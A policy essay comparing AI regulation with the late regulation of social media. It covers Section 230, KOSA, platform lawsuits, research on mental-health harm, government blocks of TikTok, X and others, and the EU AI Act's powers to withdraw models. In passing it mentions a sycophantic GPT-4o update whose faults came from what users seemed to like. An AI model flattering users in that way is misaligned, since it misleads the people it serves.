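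Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 allows a version of this. A qualified third party would test the most capable models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release based on their findings.

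In a regulatory market, companies might hire the most lenient regulator. The government could revoke that regulator's licence, but only if it could tell leniency from efficiency. This is fairly easy for frequent failures, which show up in statistics, but much harder for a catastrophe that might happen once in 20 years, because a careless regulator could go 19 years without one. Regulatory markets would let the government employ fewer experts, but it would still need good ones.

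Regulators could also use AI themselves. Currie and colleagues call for "real-time regulatory feedback loops", through which institutions would detect new behaviour in AI systems and respond quickly. An AI system could sort thousands of incident reports, test each new model overnight or compare a company's safety plan with what the company did. These uses would mostly help regulators notice problems. AI could also speed up the drafting of rules, but not the bargaining between governments that took up much of the time in the EU.

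But an agency whose AI system flags 500 possible dangers a week could develop a backlog like Project Glasswing's. It might also have to rent its best tools from the companies it regulates, in which case it would at least need a way to check the results independently.

### Is the delay a choice?

All these remedies address governments' inability to act faster, but governments are sometimes slow by choice, or because someone has persuaded them to delay, as may also have happened with social media. Wheeler counts more than 300 AI bills in the US Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, so American lawmakers are not slow for lack of draft bills.

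Choosing to wait can be sensible. Anthropic's early preference for transparency laws was a deliberate delay, as was the EU's 24-month grace period, which gave companies time to prepare. The postponement of the high-risk duties is harder to judge. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said it was meant to ensure that standards and guidelines were ready before the duties applied, and that the EU was not "backing down". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules, and that Washington had raised concerns. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks Brussels merely gave itself more time.

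Virkkunen's reason was genuine, because the standards bodies had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the postponement. But the missing standards did not force a delay. The EU began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on time, using a code of practice as a guide, although the Commission had still not requested standards for those models by October 2026. Doing the same for high-risk systems may have been harder, since those duties affect far more companies, many of which have no specialists in AI law. That is a reasonable argument for giving those companies more time, but it depends on who should bear the burden of uncertainty, and lawmakers could have decided that differently.

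## Why was social media regulated late, and what did the delay cost?

Facebook launched in 2004, and the US Congress has still not passed a general law on the safety or privacy of social media. Many people who want early AI regulation cite this delay as the mistake to avoid. But other rules came late in large part because of an early law about online platforms, which Congress passed in 1996.

### A law written for message boards

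In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post. Prodigy removed messages that broke its guidelines, so the court treated it as a publisher. Another court had already found its competitor CompuServe, which did not screen users' posts, not liable. Together, the rulings made it legally safer for an online service not to review posts. Representative Chris Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. He and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to undo it.

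Congress attached Section 230 to the Communications Decency Act, Senator James Exon's bill to make it a crime to show minors indecent material online. The bill was vague, but EFF, a digital rights group, recalls that fears about pornography were enough to get it passed. The Supreme Court struck down two of the act's provisions in 1997, but Section 230 remained law.

*Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) describes the law's two main protections. First, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, so a restaurant that suffers from a false review can sue the reviewer but usually not the site. Second, a website that removes objectionable material in good faith is not liable for removing it. The law does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. It also has exceptions, including for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex trafficking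 cases.

Courts soon read the first protection very broadly. Under older law, a distributor such as a bookshop could be liable if it knew that something it sold was unlawful. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court decided that Section 230 ruled out this kind of liability too, so a platform could ignore a complaint without becoming liable. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Senate in March 2026 that later courts extended the protection to recommendation algorithms and product design (Carson, *Learning From Section 230*).

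Section 230 also made many useful websites possible. Cox argues in The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230* that without the law, Yelp and Trip Advisor would face lawsuits over their users' bad reviews of restaurants and hotels.

The larger problem is that the law was hard to change. When Congress passed it, only 16% of Americans had internet access. Congress has amended it twice since, in 1998 and 2018. Carson thinks the law also prevented courts from working out case by case what platforms owed their users, and states from trying their own rules.

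### Why later bills stalled

Both parties now want to change Section 230, but in opposite directions. As recently as 2015, about three-quarters of each party's supporters thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes how this agreement broke down after the 2016 election. Democrats mostly want platforms to be liable for more harmful content, which would lead them to remove more of it. Republicans mostly think platforms already remove too much.

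The latest Republican attempt is the COLLUDE Act, which a Senate committee approved in November 2026. It would remove a platform's protection when the platform moderates content under government pressure. The Cato Institute's *The COLLUDE Act Punishes the Victims of Jawboning* objects that the government is the one at fault in such cases.

Federal privacy law has stalled on more technical questions. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* lists three: whether individuals can sue, whether a federal law should replace state laws, and whether companies need people's permission before using their data or only have to let them refuse. Meanwhile, 22 states have passed their own laws. At a June 2026 hearing on the latest federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, supporters wanted one national standard and critics said the bill would weaken the stronger state laws,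 according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

Congress has come closest to regulating social media on children's safety. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Never Regulated Social Media. Here Comes AI* blames lobbyists, and adds that large technology companies spent a combined $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

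On 29 June 2026 the House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. The two chambers disagree mainly about a "duty of care". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care, when designing a feature, to prevent harms that include eating disorders and depression linked to compulsive use. The House bill would instead require "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales.

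Suppose an endlessly scrolling feed keeps a 14-year-old awake every night and makes her depression worse. Under the Senate bill, the platform might have broken the law by designing the feed that way. Under the House bill, the platform would have to offer a control that limits the feature, but its policies would not have to address depression.

Supporters of KOSA think the House bill is too weak. Free speech groups worry that a duty of care would push platforms to remove lawful posts, and some also oppose the House bill. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Roll Call (*Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026) that the government may act against people who misuse a means of communication but may not redesign it.

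A Senate committee approved KOSA again on 5 August 2026. On 30 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. In November, forty-five state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*, but neither bill has become law.

Lobbying probably explains some of the delay. But legislators also disagree about free speech and the powers of the states, and a faster legislature would still have to settle those questions.

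### The courts move first

Lawyers eventually got around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design features, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, instead of over what users had posted.

In March 2026, in the first such case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed in July. Also in March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for putting profit ahead of users' safety. About 9,800 personal injury cases are pending against the four largest companies, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

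In August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks the ruling destroys most of the law's value, which was to end weak cases before they became expensive.

Later that month, Meta settled with nearly every state. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, and other reports put it at up to $18 billion. Meta will pay $5.3 billion of this only if TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements. Meta also agreed to limit minors' use of its platforms, expand parental controls and get better at identifying underage users. A court still has to approve the settlement.

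In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta plans to appeal. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Snap became the last of the four defendants to settle.

The companies have won some cases too. Curley (2026), in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive claims by four school districts.

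These cases show that courts can eventually apply existing law to a new technology, as supporters of waiting expect. But the first verdict came 22 years after Facebook launched. The verdicts and settlements are weak evidence of how much harm social media does overall, because a jury decides what happened to one person, and a company may settle only to avoid a trial.

### How much harm did social media do?

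Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook's staggered launch. It opened to Harvard students in February 2004, then to other colleges in stages, and to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a national survey of students' health to compare colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that did not have it yet. If mental health worsened more at the colleges with Facebook, a nationwide trend could not explain the difference.

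Students' mental health did worsen more, by 0.085 standard deviations on an index of poor mental health. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, as measured in other research. The most likely reason, according to the paper, is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

An effect this small can still matter when it applies to a whole population. Suppose 10% of students have symptoms above some threshold for severe depression. If symptoms follow a bell curve and every student gets worse by 0.085 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.6%, or about 16 more students in every 1,000.

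But the study looked at an early Facebook, which students used on computers and which had no news feed until September 2006. It is weak evidence of how Instagram on a phone affects a 13-year-old.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. Allcott and another team ran a later experiment with more than 35,000 people before the 2020 election and found smaller improvements in mood, of 0.060 standard deviations from leaving Facebook for six weeks and 0.041 from leaving Instagram.

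The people in these experiments left while most of their friends stayed, so the results do not show what would happen if everyone left. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students about both situations. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have other students give it up too. Many students apparently use TikTok partly because everyone else does, and would prefer that nobody did. Similarly, 40% of young Americans in a poll cited by Wake Up To Politics wished social media had never been invented. But people can regret something that did them little harm, so the poll does not measure how much harm social media did.

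The evidence on younger teenagers is more disputed. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt points out that depression and anxiety rose sharply among teenagers, especially girls, in several countries from the early 2010s, and blames smartphones and social media. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational. Teenagers who are already unhappy may simply spend more time online.

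In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Haidt and his collaborator Jean Twenge object that this analysis combines boys with girls and social media with television. They find a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily.

Reviews have not settled whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had combined very short breaks from social media, which might make people feel worse at first, with longer ones that seemed to help. In 2025 Valerio Capraro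 and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers with a wide range of views to assess 26 claims. Nearly all agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries, and that the evidence for remedies such as age limits was still preliminary.

Social media probably makes the average adult user slightly less happy. It may do much more harm to some teenagers, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health.

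The delay also accounts for only the part of the total harm that earlier rules would have prevented. If better design rules had removed a quarter of the effect in the example above, they would have spared 4 students in every 1,000. A ban might have spared all 16, but it would also have taken away everything people liked about Facebook.

### What could regulators have known, and when?

ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, doubts that policymakers could have agreed on rules 20 years ago when they cannot agree now, with much more knowledge. This is a fair point about 2004, when nobody knew what Facebook would become, but a weaker one about later years.

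By 2008, the health survey that Braghieri and colleagues used had covered Facebook's whole expansion through the colleges. A regulator with a few statisticians could have compared colleges with and without Facebook in roughly the same way about 13 years before the economists published their results, but no agency was responsible for doing so. The opportunity was also brief, because once anyone could join Facebook, there were no colleges without it left to compare.

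In 2019, Meta's own staff reported in an internal slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls' own accounts, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. But regulators could not see it until Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the slide in 2021.

Regulators knew about the privacy problems by 2011, when Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about how it shared their information. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive privacy law 15 years later, and ignorance of the problems explains very little of that delay.

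For mental health, then, the longer delay was in noticing the harm. It took 17 years for the public to see internal evidence of harm to teenagers. Members of Congress introduced the first version of KOSA within about six months of the leak and have debated it since. A legal power to suspend Facebook in 2010 would probably have made little difference, because officials had no evidence to justify using it.

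### Is AI a similar case?

In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to do better this time. Carlton and Neikrie (2023) quote the speech in *To Move Forward with AI* and warn that AI products could soon become too deeply embedded in society for anyone to hold their makers accountable.

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that social media did damage through advertising, surveillance, viral spread, lock-in and monopoly, and that AI shares all five. For example, a chatbot that earns money from advertising might recommend a product because the manufacturer paid for it, and users would find this harder to spot than an advertisement beside search results. Schneier and Sanders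 consider leaving social media unregulated the biggest mistake.

ITIF replies that regulating early could also have been a mistake. People disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less, and even a rule with a popular aim can do harm. ITIF gives the example of regulation against online sex trafficking, which can put sex workers in danger. Early restrictions on AI could also delay better medical care, more personal education and help for people with disabilities.

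What happened in 1996 partly supports ITIF. That year Congress did regulate the internet early, by passing an indecency law that the Supreme Court partly struck down in 1997. If the whole law had survived, it might have censored a great deal of ordinary conversation without addressing infinite scroll, which had not yet been invented.

But Section 230 was also an early law, and it gave an industry broad protection that Congress has hardly managed to change. This is the mistake Carson fears most. He calls such a law a "meta-law" because it settles who may govern an industry before anyone knows how to govern it. A federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, would be another meta-law. Under the argument about option value, an early law is most dangerous when it is hard to repeal, whether it restricts companies or protects them.

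How much else carries over depends on how similar the two technologies are.

| | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Mostly gradual and hard to measure | Gradual for some social effects, possibly sudden for cyberattacks or pathogens |
| Network effects | Strong, because people stay where their friends are | Weaker, though an assistant that knows its user well is hard to replace |
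| Suppliers | A few, which their networks protect from competition | A few at the frontier, with open-weight models close behind |
| Speech law | Section 230 and the First Amendment | The First Amendment, but probably not Section 230 |
| Recall | The company can switch the service off | Possible for hosted models, impossible for open-weight copies |

The most important difference between social media and AI is speed. Governments had years to correct a mistake with social media, though people were hurt in the meantime, but they may have only days if a model helps someone attack a hospital. Comparing AI with social media therefore understates the urgency of some dangers. The comparison fits others well, such as the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o resembled an engagement-driven feed in that some of its faults came from what users seemed to like.

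Weaker network effects should make a hosted AI model easier to withdraw than a social network. A person who loses access to one chatbot can start using another right away, without persuading friends to move. Switching is harder for a business that has built its software around a model, or for someone who treats a chatbot as a friend or therapist. Ease of switching also limits what withdrawing a single model can achieve, because people who want to misuse AI can switch too.

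Speech law may also be less of an obstacle. Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people write, and Carson argues that a chatbot's reply is largely the work of the company that trained it. He still wants Congress to say so explicitly, because courts have read the law too broadly before. The First Amendment would still apply, and Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom thinks it could rule out the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban AI companions for minors. A Senate committee approved the bill 22 to 0, but Jung says it defines companions so broadly that teenagers might lose access to ordinary chatbots.

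*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) notes that AI companies already face accusations of political bias like those made against social media companies. In the version published in 2025, Appel recommends responding with transparency, oversight boards and access for researchers. The accusations would be worse if a government could withdraw a model because of its political output. CSIS expects rules about content to destroy any bipartisan agreement on AI. A power to halt models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would be more likely to keep support if it explicitly excluded political content.

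Two practical lessons seem to apply to AI whatever one thinks of early regulation. First, Carlton and Neikrie want outside researchers to be able to inspect and test AI models. Haugen's leak supports their case, since companies usually learn about harm first and regulators may learn about it years later or never. Second, Facebook's slow spread through the colleges let economists measure its effects. Releasing an AI model to everyone on the same day makes such a comparison impossible, but a company could release it first in randomly chosen places and let independent researchers compare the results.

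AI developers are at least facing lawsuits much earlier than social media companies did. OpenAI is already defending several that blame ChatGPT's design for risks to children, and in November 2026 a child's parents sued Google over its Gemini chatbot in schools, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*. ChatGPT is four years old, and when Facebook was that age, hardly anyone was asking whether its design could make a teenager ill. But lawsuits usually begin after somebody has been hurt, and damages would do little to remedy an epidemic.

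## Have governments managed to halt a social media platform?

Some governments have restricted social media platforms directly instead of relying on lawsuits. Of five recent attempts, only one ended with a company permanently withdrawing a product, a rewards scheme about two weeks old. The times in the table run from the government's first formal step, such as a demand or a new law, to when the measure took effect.

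| Case | Legal basis | Time to effect | Compliance | Ways around it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards, EU | Digital Services Act | 7 days | Full, under threat | A similar scheme, which TikTok promised not to launch | Permanent withdrawal |
| TikTok, US | Sale-or-ban law of 2024 | 21 months | A year late | Other Chinese apps | Sale of most of the US business |
| X, Brazil | Supreme Court order | 2 days | Refusal, then full | VPNs, a change of servers | X returned after 39 days |
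| 26 platforms, Nepal | Registration rules and a court ruling | 7 days | Only a few platforms registered | VPNs, platforms that had registered | The government lifted the ban after 4 days and fell the next day |
| Accounts for under-16s, Australia | Online Safety Act | 12 months | Partial | False ages, use without an account | Fewer accounts, but most children still use the platforms |

### TikTok Lite and the EU's emergency tools

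In April 2024, TikTok launched a smaller app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) describes the app's rewards programme. Adults earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission feared that the programme would be addictive, especially for children, because it doubted that TikTok's age checks worked.

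The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of features like TikTok Lite's Rewards programme before launching them. TikTok announced the Lite app on 10 April, according to Newsio (2024). A week later, the Commission gave it 24 hours to submit the assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August, it promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. These promises are legally binding, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

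The threat relied on the Commission's power under the Act to order interim measures during an investigation. The Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage to users and a prima facie breach, meaning one that seems likely on a first look at the evidence. The order lasts for a fixed period, and the Commission can renew it.

The missing assessment made this much easier. According to Storyboard18's *EU opens second formal probe of TikTok under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission suspected a breach because TikTok could not produce it. The Commission still had to argue that users' mental health was at risk, but it didn't have to prove that the programme was addictive. The threat of an order was enough, so the Commission never had to issue one.

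Suspending a whole platform under the Act is far harder. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm. It then asks the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base to act. That regulator makes the company's managers produce a plan to end the breach. If the plan fails and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access for four weeks, and the court may allow the regulator to extend that period.

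The Act also has a crisis mechanism for serious threats to public security or public health. The Commission can require the largest platforms to respond for up to three months, and can extend that period once, but each platform chooses its own measures.

Ordinary proceedings under the Act take much longer. The Commission opened its case against Elon Musk's platform X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, according to *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, and parts of the investigation were still open. The TikTok Lite case closed after 105 days, according to Tech Monitor, and the programme had stopped after two days.

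Some of this difference comes from the companies, because TikTok gave in and X did not. TikTok's main app is a fairer comparison, because the same company faced much the same concern under the same law. The Commission opened a case about that app's addictive design in February 2024, two months before the Lite case, but reached preliminary findings only in February 2026. TikTok could drop a new rewards programme without changing its business, while infinite scroll was central to an app that Europeans had used for years.

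### The American TikTok law

The United States tried to force TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. On 24 April 2024, President Biden signed a law that gave the company until 19 January 2025 to complete a sale.

Under the law, app stores and hosting services that kept TikTok available after the deadline would owe up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users at the time, so total penalties could have reached $850 billion.

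TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but accepted that the government had a reason unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok, which was to stop China from collecting users' data.

TikTok then went offline in the US for 14 hours. It came back after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay enforcement. As president, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and kept extending the delay, the last time by 120 days. The law allowed one extension of at most 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced.

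The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, together own 45% of the new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%.

It is doubtful that the sale did everything Congress required. ABC30's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026) notes that the law forbids any operational relationship between ByteDance and the American business. Under the deal, the new company controls users' data, content and the recommendation algorithm, but ByteDance still owns TikTok's commercial operations in the US, according to Infobae's *El Departamento de Justicia de EE. UU. concluye que ya no es* (2026).

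Two investors in rival companies have challenged the deal in court, and the case was still pending in July. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, reports that the Justice Department argues they sued too late and lack standing, meaning the deal did not injure them in a way that lets them sue. If the court agrees, it may be hard to find anyone who can make a president enforce such a law.

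The law did change who controls the data and the algorithm, which ByteDance had resisted for years. But the sale came 21 months after the law was signed, and for the second half of that time TikTok operated in defiance of the law with the president's approval.

### Blocks in Brazil and Nepal

Brazil and Nepal acted within days by ordering internet providers to block access.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block accounts, many of which he accused of spreading disinformation or attacking democracy. X refused, and in August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office. Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating there to have a local representative, and the Marco Civil, the country's main internet law, lets courts suspend services that break certain rules. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a representative. On 30 August he ordered X's suspension, and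 internet providers began blocking it within a day. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the order on 2 September.

People could still reach X through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user seem to be in another country. Moraes threatened anyone who did so with a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000. Starlink, an internet provider that Musk also controls, at first refused to block X, then gave in. In September X changed the servers that carried its traffic, which briefly brought it back for many Brazilians. X said it had restored access inadvertently, but Moraes fined the company.

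Brazil's block on X lasted 39 days. X had about 20 million users in the country. Within days, more than 2 million people, most of them Brazilian, joined its smaller rival Bluesky. X then named a representative, blocked the disputed accounts and paid its fines, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes let it return on 8 October. The suspension achieved what the court wanted, but it also cut off millions of people who had broken no law.

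Nepal had required platforms to register with the government since 2023, but most large ones had not registered. After the Supreme Court ruled in support of registration, the government gave them seven days to comply. On 4 September 2025 it ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. TikTok stayed online because it had registered after an earlier nine-month ban.

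Many Nepalis used the blocked apps to talk to relatives working abroad. Young people were already angry about corruption, and videos of politicians' children living in luxury had spread online. On 8 September, large crowds protested in Kathmandu and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day protesters set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all. A former chief justice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister and called an election for March 2026.

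Nepal's ban probably did not cause the uprising alone, since the protesters' main complaint was corruption, but it gave millions of people a grievance on the same day. Nepal blocked most of the substitutes people could have switched to, whereas Brazil blocked only one platform, which had many substitutes, and the block ended when the company gave in.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia has restricted who can have a social media account without shutting down the platforms. Its parliament passed a minimum-age law in November 2024 and gave companies a year to prepare. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

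The companies removed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January and another 310,000 by early March, according to Millennium Post's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*. These numbers are a poor measure of how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, measured this more directly by surveying 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch YouTube and some other services without an account.

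Only 12% of the children who still had an account had used tricks such as make-up or someone else's identity card to get around the age checks. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had accounts that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety* adds that some platforms offered facial age estimates to children who had already said they were 14 or 15, although these estimates are least reliable close to 16.

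*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, also found little change. It compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. If the law worked well, social media use should jump at 16, but the study found no clear jump. However, only 408 teenagers completed it, and the researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Daily use did fall among those aged 14 and 15, from 78% to 69%, while it rose among those over 16.

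Most children told eSafety that the law had made no difference to them, though three months is too short to judge its effect on health. Some moved to other services. The share using Pinterest, which the restrictions did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children used messaging apps and played online games more often. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23% to 33%. More encouragingly, the share of children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85% to 74%. If young people use these platforms partly because everyone else does, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with students and TikTok, a change in that belief could eventually matter more than the first round of deleted accounts.

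Compliance may have improved since those surveys. Meta had removed 1,536,000 accounts by early December 2026, about half of them since July, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Meta credits better AI detection. The Australian government had also doubled the maximum fine, to A$109.2 million, and given eSafety more power to demand evidence. In October the communications minister said she expected lawsuits against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*). But a year after the law took effect, eSafety was still investigating.

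Reddit and a libertarian group have asked Australia's highest court to strike down the country's teen social media ban. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The government replied that the burden is "indirect and modest", since children can still see some content without an account and the law favours no political view (The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government*). The court has not yet ruled.

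### Would an AI model be easier to halt?

Halting a new AI model can be like halting the TikTok Lite rewards programme. The model often replaces an older one in a product people already use, so for the first few weeks the company can bring the old one back, and customers lose only the improvement. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o. After a year, businesses may have built their own products on the model, and halting it would be more like halting TikTok itself. The period when a halt is easy may also be very short. TikTok Lite had reached two countries after two weeks, but the GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users in two days.

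Requiring companies to submit a risk assessment before release would help a government act in that time, because officials can show that a document is missing much faster than they can prove that a model is dangerous. The requirement would help less against a company that submits a careful but mistaken assessment.

Halting a platform is politically harder when it has many users, especially if those users can vote. TikTok has more than 200 million users in the US (Huamani, 2026), and Trump has credited the app with helping him win young voters. Australia's law also affects popular platforms, but the people who lose their accounts are too young to vote. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) found that 82% of Australian adults support the restrictions, with support lowest, at 73%, among those under 30. The American case is probably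 the better guide to AI, because withdrawing a popular model would take it away from voters and their employers, although disabling one dangerous capability would affect far fewer of them.

The American TikTok case also shows that a president can, in practice, suspend a law that Congress has passed and the Supreme Court has unanimously upheld. An AI law that relied on the president to enforce it would have the same weakness, and Trump has already rejected the idea of slowing AI. Brazil avoided this problem by letting a court act, but one judge could cut off 20 million people before any colleague had reviewed the order.

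Halting an AI model would often burden speech less than blocking a social network, which separates people from their audience and from each other. Someone who loses one chatbot can usually still publish whatever they like. The reason for the halt also matters. A model's ability to attack computer networks would be a reason similar to the data concerns that the Supreme Court accepted, while an order based on the model's political answers would be closer to Brazil's dispute with X, which began with what particular people had posted.

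People in Brazil and Nepal could get around the blocks with a VPN because the platforms were still running abroad. A VPN would not help them reach a hosted AI model that the company had switched off everywhere. It would still work if the company cut off access in only one country, or if internet providers did the blocking, as some governments have had them do with chatbots.

People can switch AI models more easily than social networks, but whether this weakens a halt depends on the halt's purpose. In Brazil, the users who left for Bluesky put more pressure on X to obey. In the US, hundreds of thousands of people joined RedNote, another Chinese app, in the days before the TikTok deadline, and their move did nothing to keep their data out of China. If a halt were meant to make an AI company fix its model, losing users would add to the pressure on the company. If it were meant to keep a dangerous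 ability away from attackers, it would be undermined if they could switch to another model with the same ability.

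## Which powers to halt an AI model are already law?

The European Commission used the Digital Services Act against TikTok Lite, and since 2 August 2026 it has also had powers over general-purpose AI models. Most other governments have weaker powers or none, though the United States found such a power in an export law.

### The EU's AI Act

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its "first tool of choice" is technical talks with companies, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to a Commission web page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

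Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a company to hand over documents and information. If these do not show whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists may prompt such an investigation.

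*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for all the access that a company's own employees have, including to the weights. It can also make the company turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

The power to halt a model is in *Article 93*, which lets the Commission "request" that a company comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a company reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal has no such condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The wording is therefore loosest for the most drastic measure, although a court would probably still expect strong evidence.

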